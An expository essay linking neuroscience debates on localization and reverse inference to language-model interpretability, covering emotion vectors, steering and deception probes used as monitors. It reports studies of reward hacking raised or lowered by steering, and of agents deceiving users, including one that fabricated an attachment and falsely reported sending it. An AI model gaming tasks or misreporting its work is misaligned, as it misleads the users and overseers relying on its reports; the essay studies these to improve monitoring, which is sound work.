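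In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, asking for an emotion worked in 84% to 96% of cases. Steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model resist negative emotions. If they are right, the model could still express anger even though steering failed to trigger it, much as electrical stimulation can fail to produce fear in a healthy brain.

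Even in this study, the team found the emotion directions first, then chose neurons by how much they contributed to those directions. Steering along the directions, without selecting any neurons or heads, already produced the intended emotion nine times out of ten in the main model.

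## The case that a concept is a direction spread over many neurons

Wang and colleagues went on from studying directions to studying neurons and heads, but many interpretability researchers would stop at the direction. They think a concept such as desperation or refusal is a fixed weighting over thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Each neuron contributes a little, and no neuron, head or layer has to be special.

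### How a faint signal adds up

Suppose a network reads calm stories and desperate ones, and the activity of 100 neurons, averaged over each set of stories, differs between the sets by a vector of length 3. If the difference is spread equally, each neuron's average activity differs by 0.3, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. Suppose also that each neuron's activity varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other neurons.

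In a single neuron, the values for the two kinds of story overlap almost completely, with centers 0.3 standard deviations apart. Guessing the kind of story from that neuron works 56% of the time. If each of the 100 neurons is given a weight of 0.1 and the results are added, the difference between the centers becomes 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. The noise still has a standard deviation of 1, because the squared weights sum to 1. The centers are therefore three standard deviations apart, and guesses are right 93% of the time.

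A search that tests neurons one at a time would miss this. With 20 stories of each kind and the usual correction for running 100 tests, fewer than one neuron would pass on average. The researcher might conclude that these neurons have nothing to do with desperation, when all 100 carry information about it.

The direction has its own drawback, because the researcher has to estimate 100 weights to use it. Weights estimated from the same 40 stories would give only roughly the right direction and sort about 85% of new stories correctly. With a thousand stories of each kind, the estimate would be nearly perfect.

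Shared noise is a more serious problem, because adding up many neurons cancels only the noise they don't share. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the noise along the direction would grow to 3.3, and the centers would be only 0.9 standard deviations apart.

### More concepts than neurons

If concepts are directions, a network could also store more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. The network can recover the right concept by discarding negative readings. When two concepts are active together at that strength, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few concepts are active at a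 time.

Large networks have far more room. The residual stream of one model discussed below has 4,608 dimensions, so at most 4,608 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But if a hundred thousand directions were drawn at random, probably no two would have a cosine above 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. If concepts had directions this close to perpendicular, each active concept would disturb the reading of the others only slightly.

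If a network uses superposition, a typical neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. It will then fail any test of specificity, even if each direction it contributes to is nearly specific to one concept. So failing to find a "deception neuron" is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic released in April 2026. It looked for directions for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the method in detail and repeats it on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that has had no training as an assistant. The method has five steps:

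1. Claude writes short stories about a character who feels a given emotion, without using the word for it. With 100 topics, 171 emotions and 12 stories for each combination, there are 205,200 stories.
2. The model under study reads each story. The researchers record its residual stream and average it from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They average these records over all the stories for one emotion and subtract the average over all 171. Because every emotion has the same topics, most of what the topics contribute cancels out.
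4. They record the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, find the main directions in which that activity varies, and remove those directions from every emotion vector. They remove enough of them to account for half of the variation.
5. They analyze the vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way up.

Averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion makes the estimates precise. The fourth step reduces shared noise, meaning activity that varies for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as the format of a conversation. This noise could otherwise obscure the signal. In Gemma, the step removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors.

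Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had to generate new ones and checked 300 by hand. All but two clearly showed the intended emotion. One of the two was supposed to show a perplexed character but showed a guilty one.

### The shape of the emotion space

With 171 directions, researchers can compare how close emotions are to each other. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" have almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.987, and "joyful" is nearly as close to "happy". Emotions with similar meanings therefore have overlapping directions, unlike the nearly perpendicular directions that superposition would allow for unrelated concepts.

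Principal component analysis finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. In both models, the first axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The second is roughly arousal, from calm to worked up. Hollowell compared positions on these axes with ratings that people gave 45 of the emotions in a 1977 study.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation on the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
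| Share of variation on the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first axis with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second axis with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 emotions, the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The arousal result is also less certain than it looks in the table. It disappeared from the second axis when Hollowell computed the axes from the 45 rated emotions alone, and it held only in the later layers. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated but not arousal.

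When a computer sorted Gemma's emotion vectors into ten groups, the groups for joy, anger and fear were also much like Claude's. The other groups had less distinct boundaries, and about a third of the assignments changed when the sorting started from a different random point.

Hollowell also tested whether the vectors behave the same way on ordinary text. Across 723 documents, emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two measures of similarity. However, much of that agreement is to be expected, because two nearly identical vectors will give nearly the same scores on almost any text. If the model's activity varied equally in all directions, the two measures would match exactly, whatever the vectors represented.

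Another of Hollowell's checks gave less favorable results. For at least 52% of the emotions, the vector was most active on a token that carries no concept of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. A passage that strongly activates a vector usually concerns the emotion, but the most active token is a poor guide to what the vector represents.

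### Where in the stack is the direction?

The arrangement of the emotions changes little over much of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found it relatively stable in Claude from the early-middle layers onward. In Gemma, which has 46 layers, Hollowell compared the arrangement at every layer with the one at layer 31, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 |
|---|---|
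| 0–11 | about 0.89 |
| 12–21 | about 0.90 |
| 22–26 | rises to 0.98 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 |

A concept's stability across layers is weaker evidence against a single location than it appears, because the additive residual stream guarantees some of that stability. A concept computed entirely at layer 24 could still be readable at layer 34. Stability shows that the information is available at many depths, but not which layers produced it.

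Much of Gemma's emotion geometry is present before the first layer, in the fixed vector that the model looks up for each token. Those vectors give a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings. Some of this structure probably reflects vocabulary, since stories about grief and stories about joy use different words even when the writer avoids naming the emotion. Arousal depends more on processing, and its correlation with human ratings rises from 0.18 at the start to 0.67 by layer 31. When Hollowell converts the emotion vectors into scores for the next token, recognizable emotion words begin to score highly between layers 22 and 26.

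*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found a similar change with depth in models that handle both images and text. It derived an anger vector for Qwen3-VL from photographs of faces. Halfway through the model's layers, the vector favored words for a suit and for family members, which describe what was in the pictures. Two thirds of the way through, it favored words such as "brutal" and Chinese words for toughness. A researcher who used the halfway vector to measure anger would also have been measuring clothing.

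### An emotional subspace across layers

Before *Emotion Concepts*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) drew the comparison with neuroscience explicitly in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They cite the 2012 meta-analysis and conclude that emotion in language models fits the constructionist picture better than the locationist one. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Their training text was neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that the versions would differ mainly in emotion. They extracted a subspace from the model's activity. A subspace here is a small set of directions that together capture most of that difference.

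The order of the emotions along the first three directions was similar from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80. The first direction again resembled valence, but the second looked more like a sense of control, and arousal appeared only on the fourth. Valence is therefore the only axis on which this study clearly agrees with the later work on Claude and Gemma.

Reichman and colleagues then compared the subspace with eight sets of human writing, including Reddit comments, news headlines and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average direction for each emotion was close to the one from the rewritten sentences, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.94. Probes trained to name the emotion had average accuracies between 39% and 47%. On one collection of tweets, in both English and Spanish, four of the five models scored 11%, the same as guessing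 among nine emotions. The directions carried over to new text better than the ability to classify individual sentences did.

The team scored each neuron by how well its activity separated one emotion from all the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer scored above 0.9 for a given one of Ekman's six emotions, ranging from 48% for fear to 98% for sadness. The share was 76% in the first layer and stayed close to that through the last. It was slightly higher in feed-forward steps (79%) than in attention steps (76.5%). The team concluded that emotional information is spread broadly and redundantly through the network.

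These percentages are hard to accept as described. A neuron that responds more to sadness than to nearly everything else can't also do so for surprise, anger and happiness. If each emotion has the same number of sentences, a neuron's nine scores must average exactly 0.5. Yet the reported figures, including 88% for envy, excitement and neutral text, imply that the average neuron scored above 0.9 for about seven of the nine. Either the number of sentences per emotion varied widely or the comparison differed from the one the paper describes. The stable order across layers is better evidence for a distributed code.

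Even if the percentages are right, most neurons here would be good detectors by themselves, unlike in the worked example, where each neuron was nearly useless alone. "Distributed" can mean that many units each hold a little of the information or that they each hold most of it. Removing half the neurons would weaken the signal noticeably in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

### What happens to claims about layers and heads

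A direction can be easy to measure even when no single component produces most of it. Suppose ten attention heads each write 0.3 along a "desperation" direction, for a total of 3 against noise of 1. Ablating one head lowers the total to 2.7, and the share of stories that a probe sorts correctly falls from 93% to about 91%. A researcher who ablated the heads one at a time would find that none mattered much. Removing the direction itself would eliminate the whole signal.

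Research on heads and layers is still useful, but researchers can ask which heads write along the refusal direction and which later parts respond to it, rather than which head contains refusal. They can already identify the heads that write along it with the scoring method that Huang and colleagues used.

A range of layers, such as Gemma's layers 22 to 26, may be where a direction takes its final form without being the only part of the network that the concept depends on. Freezing the weights in that range wouldn't necessarily protect the behavior, because training could change what later layers do with the direction. This is consistent with what happened when Lee and colleagues attacked the published "safety layers", which failed to preserve refusals.

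Claims about directions have a weakness that claims about attention heads lack, because the subtraction in the third step produces a vector whatever the labels are. Subtracting the average for all stories from the average for stories about people named Marcus would produce one too. Labeling a vector "desperation" is justified only if it picks out desperation in new material and affects behavior as desperation should. A concept such as refusal may also have more than one direction.

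### Adding and removing a direction

The pattern classifiers that neuroscientists train on brain scans are also directions, but neuroscientists can only read the patterns. They cannot raise the activity of thousands of voxels in the exact proportions of a "fear" pattern to test whether the volunteer becomes afraid.

In a network, steering does the equivalent, and removal is just as simple. If v is a direction of length 1 and x is the residual stream, then

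x − (x·v)v

removes whatever part of x lies along v. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

Sofroniew and colleagues reported that steering Claude with emotion vectors can induce misaligned behavior. A later study, *Breaking Bad* (2026), gives a sense of how large such effects can be in reward hacking, where a model makes a task appear solved without solving it. The researchers built a "task badness" direction, which tracks whether a task is going badly, and steered with it on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. On one task, the model cheated 41% of the time without steering. Adding the direction raised this to 75% at a dose of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25. On another task, where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction steadily reduced cheating. It did so more than any other independently built direction in the comparison, and the researchers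 distinguish its effect from mere desperation.

They also checked whether subtracting the direction had damaged the model. At a dose of −0.5, it still solved a solvable version of the task in all 20 attempts. But they point out that this check would miss a model that wrongly registers failed attempts as passes, because the attempts on the solvable task did pass. A drop in cheating could therefore come from a model that no longer detects its failures.

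Reichman and colleagues intervened less directly. For each emotion, they trained a small additional network to shift activity within the emotional subspace until the model named that emotion when asked about a text. In Llama, the share of answers naming the target emotion rose from 9% to 83% on English text, with little measured change in the text's meaning. This shows that intervening in the subspace can change the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the subspace to judge emotions, because the team trained the additional network to produce those answers. Results also varied erratically with the number of directions the additional network could use. For sadness in French texts, success was 0% with one direction, almost 100% with two and 38% with three.

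An emotion vector can steer a model without doing what an emotion does in an animal. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects to Anthropic's description of Claude as having "functional emotions". In people and animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, the speed of decisions and motivation as events unfold. Goldenberg finds that Claude's representations change its output without reorganizing its processing in this way. The objection concerns the word "emotion", so a developer can accept it and still use the vector to reduce cheating.

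The geometry is another reason for caution about the parallel with brains. Valence is the leading axis in the networks and divides people's ratings of emotions, but the Bayesian model and the movie study showed little sign of it in brain activity. The networks therefore resemble what people say about emotions more closely than they resemble brain activity during emotions. We would expect this of systems trained on text, especially since part of the structure is already present in Gemma's vectors for single tokens. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* calls it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model.

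---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not draw on S5, the Anthropic paper. The researcher marked it "check before use". The tool had refused the paper as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and I see nothing here showing that anyone has cleared it. The section's account of that study comes from Hollowell and the other pages, so it leaves out the steering numbers for preferences, reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy, Claude's shift from word-level content to planned response, and the paper's stated limitations, including that the vectors track the locally relevant emotion. I can add these if you confirm that S5 may be used.

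## Does activity in the expected place show that the concept is at work?

A 2007 report on brain scans of American voters concluded that people who disliked the presidential candidate John Edwards felt disgust when they saw his picture, because their insula was active. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack quotes this claim and others like it in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. Locationists pair the insula with disgust, but it is also active when people are angry or have a full stomach, so the voters may have felt no disgust.

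Inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found this reasoning in nearly every imaging paper, including Poldrack's own. For example, one team saw more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when rats nursed their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that nursing was more rewarding.

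The argument is logically invalid because other things may activate the striatum, even if reward always does. The activity can still be evidence of reward, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

### How much an active region tells us

The rule is

P(state | active) = P(active | state) × P(state) / P(active)

P(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before anyone looks at the scan. The result is the posterior, the probability afterward. P(active) covers every way the region can become active:

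P(active) = P(active | state) × P(state) + P(active | no state) × P(no state)

Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%, because clouds are not specific to rain.

*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, which discusses the legal and social uses of scans, treats a reverse inference as valid only if the pattern is specific to the state. Under Bayes' rule, however, a pattern can still be good evidence for a state if it appears rarely enough in other states.

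Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He drew a cube 20 millimeters wide in the region and counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons then in the BrainMap database reported activity inside it.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

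If language is as likely as not beforehand, its posterior probability is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or 0.69. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2.3:1, so the Bayes factor, the number that multiplies the odds, is 2.3. It equals the first share in the bottom row divided by the second. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong, so activity in the brain's most famous language area is weak evidence of language.

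The posterior also depends on the prior. About 27% of the comparisons in BrainMap involved language. With that as the prior, the posterior is 45%, so most comparisons with activity in Broca's area would not involve language. With a prior of 10%, the posterior is 20%. Inactivity in Broca's area is even weaker evidence, because four out of five language comparisons showed no activity there. It lowers a prior of 50% only to 47%.

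The counts may understate the region's selectivity. Poldrack warns that BrainMap's categories were coarse, and a memory experiment that used written words may have counted as "not language" although its volunteers were reading. The Bayes factor also depended on the size of the cube, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. This supports the locationists' complaint that large regions hide specialized ones, although even 4.5 is far from conclusive.

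More data would make the Bayes factor more precise without making it larger. This issue came up in a dispute that began in 2015, when Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used a much bigger database, Neurosynth, to argue that the upper part of the anterior cingulate is selective for pain. They compared z-scores, which measure how confidently we can rule out chance. Yarkoni objected in *Still not selective* that the argument needed probabilities. The Broca's area counts, for example, give a z-score of about 8.5, which is very strong evidence that the region has some link with language, but the Bayes factor is still only 2.3.

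### Can a decoder do better?

One reply is to measure how often a pattern classifier, or decoder, correctly classifies the mental state in new scans, rather than guess what a region's activity means. Varoquaux and Thirion made this case in *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (2014), describing decoding as a route to principled reverse inference. A decoder can also use combinations of regions, which Poldrack had suggested might be more selective than single regions.

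The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan add that a decoder doesn't depend on what a region does in other laboratories' experiments. It learns the patterns for two mental processes within one experiment, then matches a new scan to the closer pattern.

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf accepts that decoders predict well but denies that this solves the problem. Weiskopf uses "predictive reverse inference" for the claim that certain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process. A "functional reverse inference" adds that the activity is a sign because its job is to carry out that process. Activity can be a reliable sign without having that job, just as smoke is a reliable sign of fire without burning anything. A neural signature of deception, Weiskopf writes, could be good enough for a court without tracking how the brain produces the intent to deceive.

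Decoders will use helpful information from any source. In one study, a classifier could detect whether people had just won or lost from 30% of all voxels, in nearly every major part of the brain. Few neuroscientists would conclude that the function of nearly every part of the brain is to process wins and losses.

Even the classifier's weights can mislead. Suppose region 1 carries a signal of the person's mental state plus twice the scanner's drift, while region 2 measures only the drift. Subtracting twice region 2 from region 1 leaves just the signal, so the best classifier gives its larger weight to region 2, which contains no information about the mental state. Weiskopf describes a published example with the same two-to-one weights. Similarly, in a neural network, the neurons with the largest weights in a deception probe may have nothing to do with deception.

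The problem of shared regions also applies here. One team trained a classifier to tell from activity in an area near the top of the brain whether people were moving their eyes left or right, and it was correct about 70% of the time. When the team applied the same classifier to people doing arithmetic, it classified 61% of additions as rightward movements and 49% of subtractions as leftward ones, which is no better than guessing. The team concluded that the area takes part in both eye movements and arithmetic. But someone who saw only the classifier's output would often think that a person adding two numbers was looking to the right.

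The central objection, as Weiskopf puts it in *What Decoding Can’t Do*, is that classifiers "are not designed to track causes". For example, a company may predict very well which customers are about to leave, but an offer would persuade only about half of them to stay. Weiskopf still thinks decoders are useful for choosing where to intervene and what to explain.

Decoding also has a weakness as a method of prediction. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that decoders achieve high accuracy on narrow sets of tasks, but that there is little evidence they work at new sites, with new designs or on new groups of people. The newest deception probes have much the same problem.

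### An alarm on a language model

A developer who monitors a model with a deception probe needs only a predictive reverse inference, which means the probe's alarms have to be usually right, for whatever reason. The same formula gives the probability that an alarm is right.

Take an invented probe that fires on 90% of deceptive outputs and 5% of honest ones, and suppose that one output in 1,000 is deceptive. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also fires on 4,995 of the 99,900 honest outputs. The share of alarms that are right is

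90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

This probe has a Bayes factor of 18, which counts as strong evidence and is eight times the figure for Broca's area. But 98% of its alarms are false, because honest outputs outnumber deceptive ones by 999 to one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the probe would have to fire on fewer than one in 1,000 honest outputs while still catching 90% of the deceptive ones.

A probe like this can still be useful, because someone who reads every flagged output would find 90% of the deceptions by reading 5% of the text. But a developer who treated each alarm as proof, or shut the model down at each one, would nearly always be wrong. A second probe of the same quality would raise the share of correct alarms to about 24% if the two probes' errors were independent. Two probes that read the same activity probably make many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

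*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models deceived users when given everyday tasks in simulated apps and put under pressure, for example by a corrupted file or a notice from a supposed authority. Another model compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. It judged Gemini 3.1 Pro deceptive in 24.8% of the runs it could decide, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472.

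If the invented probe worked equally well on all three models, its alarms in this test would be right 86% of the time for Gemini, 24% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% for Claude Opus 5. An alarm is therefore less likely to be right when the model is more honest. The researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models to deceive, so deception is probably less common in ordinary use.

The team also trained real probes. The best one was for detecting falsification, meaning explicit false claims that the record contradicts. Its AUROC was 0.979, so a randomly chosen deceptive run would outscore a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would set off far too many alarms. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all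 of them. These rates are per turn, and runs averaged about 16 turns, so an honest run had many chances to set off a false alarm.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar text

These rates apply only to text like the text in the test. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the middle layer of Llama and Qwen models to recognize answers that hide or misstate facts in the prompt. The probes did very well on new examples from the collection they were trained on, but much worse on examples from a different collection. The table compares these probes with the earlier examples.

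| Evidence | Active when the state is present | Active when it is absent | Bayes factor | Posterior at a prior of 50% | Posterior at a prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's area, for language | 19% | 8.5% | 2.3 | 69% | 0.2% |
| Invented deception probe | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% | 1.8% |
| Real probe, same collection | 90% | under 3% | over 30 | over 96% | over 2.9% |
| Real probe in Qwen, other collection | 90% | over 30% | under 3 | under 75% | under 0.3% |
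| Real probe in Llama 8B, other collection | 99% | about 50% | about 2 | about 66% | about 0.2% |

On unfamiliar text, the worst of these probes is about as informative as activity in Broca's area. The other Llama probes transferred better, so the loss isn't inevitable, but it can occur even when the task stays the same. The team trained one probe on answers that people or other models had written, then tested it on Llama 8B's own answers. At the thresholds that caught the most lies, the probe also flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

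The probe also worked much better when a prompt told the model to deceive. In those cases it nearly always scored the deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same question, but when the model deceived without instructions, it did little better than chance. The probe may have learned to recognize a model following an order to lie. The sample of unprompted lies was small, though, and some of the labels look doubtful. In one published example, a priest asks a logistics assistant about the safety of donated shipments. The answers labeled "truthful" and "deceptive" both tell the priest that explosives got through the checkpoint, so the probe may have been right to give them the same low score, 0.09.

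Despite their high false-alarm rates, the probes still worked for their intended use, which was to decide during training which answers needed a more careful judge. In a simpler version, training penalized every flagged answer, honest or not. Even when the probe flagged about half of the honest answers, the final model was no more deceptive than one trained with the standard version. A company can tolerate many more false alarms when each one only wastes a training example than when it uses the probe to accuse a model of deception.

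Perfect scores are also a reason for suspicion. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The probe scored 1.000 for every combination of subjects. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the template the lies shared instead of anything about deception. Testing on a different subject doesn't check for this, because the template stays the same.

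If probes recognize particular kinds of lie, a developer could train one for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for this approach. It trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on ten collections of more realistic deception. In one comparison, it ran every probe on a collection and reported the best performer. This shows how well detection could work if someone already knew which probe to use, but a monitor has to choose before the lie occurs.

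Another approach breaks the model's activity into thousands of rarely active features and has a language model label them. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) looked at such features in a Google model during a game in which players benefit from lying. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples of clear lying, so anyone who took their inactivity as a sign of honesty would have missed most of the lies. Only one feature labeled for secrecy was reliably active. The deception features may respond to text about deception, and a model can lie without writing any.

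Features of this kind also don't clearly improve a trained probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes that used the features with probes that used the raw activity of a Gemma model, and on most datasets the features gave similar or slightly lower scores. The main exception was a dataset in which the model lies to avoid giving out harmful information. The features helped some probes there, apparently by separating deception from other signals related to safety.

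### A probe for feelings that nobody expressed

Sofroniew and colleagues, who identified emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also report a probe that failed. They wanted to know whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, even while the character is talking about something else. They generated dialogues in which an introduction described how a character felt. The character then expressed the feeling, hid it or talked about an unrelated matter. The researchers tested whether a probe could identify the emotion from the model's activity during the character's turns. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time.

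| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion naturally expressed | 71.3% |
| Emotion hidden | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, writing a story | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, discussing other people | 82.6% |

Many papers would have stopped after testing the probe on held-out dialogues like these. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched a large set of natural documents for the passages that activated the probe most. The activity was very weak, and the top passages had little recognizable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They think that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, is either stored in a form that a linear probe can't read or looked up from earlier text when it is needed.

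The probe was more accurate on some unexpressed emotions than on openly expressed ones, which would be strange if it were detecting the emotion. Perhaps the introduction had already described the feeling, and the probe picked up traces of that description.

Even when a vector works on natural text, people can misjudge whose emotion it represents. In one of the team's prompts, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased the activity of the "terrified" vector in Claude's later layers. The team interprets this activity as the model's assessment of the situation. The user isn't terrified, and the activity doesn't show that Claude is.

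### What would settle a particular case

Defenders of probes can point out that these failures can all be fixed. Poldrack had to rely on other people's published experiments, but researchers can test a probe on as many honest texts as they like. If 3,000 of them produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate on texts of that kind is very likely below 0.1%. If a probe fires on fiction about liars or on honest mistakes, researchers will find out as soon as they test it on such texts, and they can then retrain it.

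A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate without labeling anything. If nearly all outputs in ordinary use are honest, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of outputs the probe flags is close to the false-alarm rate. In the invented case, the probe flags 5.1% of outputs and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The developer can then estimate the posterior directly by checking a random sample of alarms, without a formula or an assumed prior, which is an advantage over brain imaging.

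A researcher can measure a probe's specificity on millions of ordinary outputs, but these don't help much in measuring its detection rate, the share of unprompted lies it catches. That requires real deceptions, which are scarce in the most honest models, and the evidence from Llama suggests that lies told on request are a poor substitute.

A fair test of a deception probe would therefore use lies that the model told without being instructed to lie, and would identify them from a record that doesn't depend on the probe. *AgentDecept* includes a suitable task, in which an agent has to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. A deception probe should fire on the second report but not on the first, although both agents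 failed at the same step.

The researcher would fix the threshold in advance and run the probe on many such pairs. The test should also include honest errors, fiction and discussions of lying, in about the proportions that occur in real use. If most alarms at that threshold come from real deceptions, an alarm is good evidence of deception in that setting. If the probe also detects most of the known deceptions, the absence of an alarm is evidence of honesty.

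A probe that passed would still not show where the deception takes place. To test probes on Gemini's runs, Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read one of that model's layers. Such a probe could become an excellent monitor without reading any activity from Gemini, the model that produced the lies.

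## Can different parts produce the same behavior?

Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different parts to produce the same result. If a model can produce a false report in two different ways, a probe trained on one may never react to the other. When the probe detects nothing, that is evidence of honesty only if a deception would have passed through the part of the model that the probe reads.

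The genetic code is the standard example of different parts producing the same result. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and the 64 possible groups stand for only 20 amino acids. Four groups with the same first two letters all stand for serine, so a mutation in the third letter does no harm (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025, *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*).

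Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, occurs throughout biology. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. An airliner's two identical fuel pumps are redundant, while its wheel brakes and engines are degenerate because either can slow it on the runway, the engines by reversing their thrust. Dirty fuel could block both pumps, but ice on the runway weakens the brakes without affecting the engines. The engines also propel the plane, and degenerate parts often have other jobs like this, so we shouldn't expect them to be specific to one function.

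Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to mental functions in 2002. If either of two brain systems can carry out a task, a patient who loses one of them can still do it. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the damaged system had nothing to do with the task.

Ozkirli and colleagues explain that degeneracy can exist within one person, who uses different brain systems on different occasions, or between people, who use different systems from one another. Either kind is a bigger problem for consistency than for specificity. Suppose three brain systems can each produce fear, and each does so in a third of fearful episodes. Even if all three are active only during fear, each will be inactive in two thirds of those episodes. A study that pooled the episodes would find a weak association between each system and fear, and might miss that all three are dedicated to it.

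### Averaging hides the alternatives

Most imaging studies average over trials and people, which makes degeneracy hard to see. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, gives the example of an imprecise machine that computes square roots. Given 4, it sometimes returns about 2 and sometimes about −2, and both answers are correct. But the average of many runs is close to 0, which isn't a square root of 4.

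Real nervous systems can produce the same behavior with different parts. One well-studied circuit drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its cells and connections differ measurably between animals, even when it produces the same rhythm. Bernard notes that a drug blocking one type of channel in the cells might weaken the rhythm in one such circuit and do nothing in another.

Khan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Neural Model for Mapping Degenerate Neural Architectures*, simulated how degeneracy would affect a brain-scan study of fear. The simulated scans covered neutral trials and three kinds of fearful trial. In one version, every fearful trial activated the same areas. In another, each kind of fearful trial had its own pattern, and in a third the patterns also differed between people. The standard analysis worked well on the first version, but on the other two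 it produced a blend that misrepresented the individual trials. With enough volunteers, such a blend could be statistically significant and reproducible in other laboratories.

The researchers' own method allows fearful trials to differ from one another. It plots each person's scan from each trial as a point on a flat map, where points are close together if the brain activity was similar. The researchers tell the program which person and trial each scan comes from, but not which trials were meant to be frightening. In the first version, the points formed two clusters, one neutral and one fearful. In the second they formed four, and in the third some of these also split by person. The method failed only when the noise was worse than in typical fMRI data.

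Khan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated scans, so their results don't show that fear is degenerate. Even on real scans, separate clusters would be ambiguous, since fear of a snake and fear of a cliff might form two clusters only because snakes and cliffs look different.

### Panic without an amygdala

Patients provide more direct evidence. S.M., who has no working amygdalae, showed no fear when Feinstein and colleagues exposed her to live snakes. In 2013 Feinstein's team tested S.M. and two other women with damage to both amygdalae. Each took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation.

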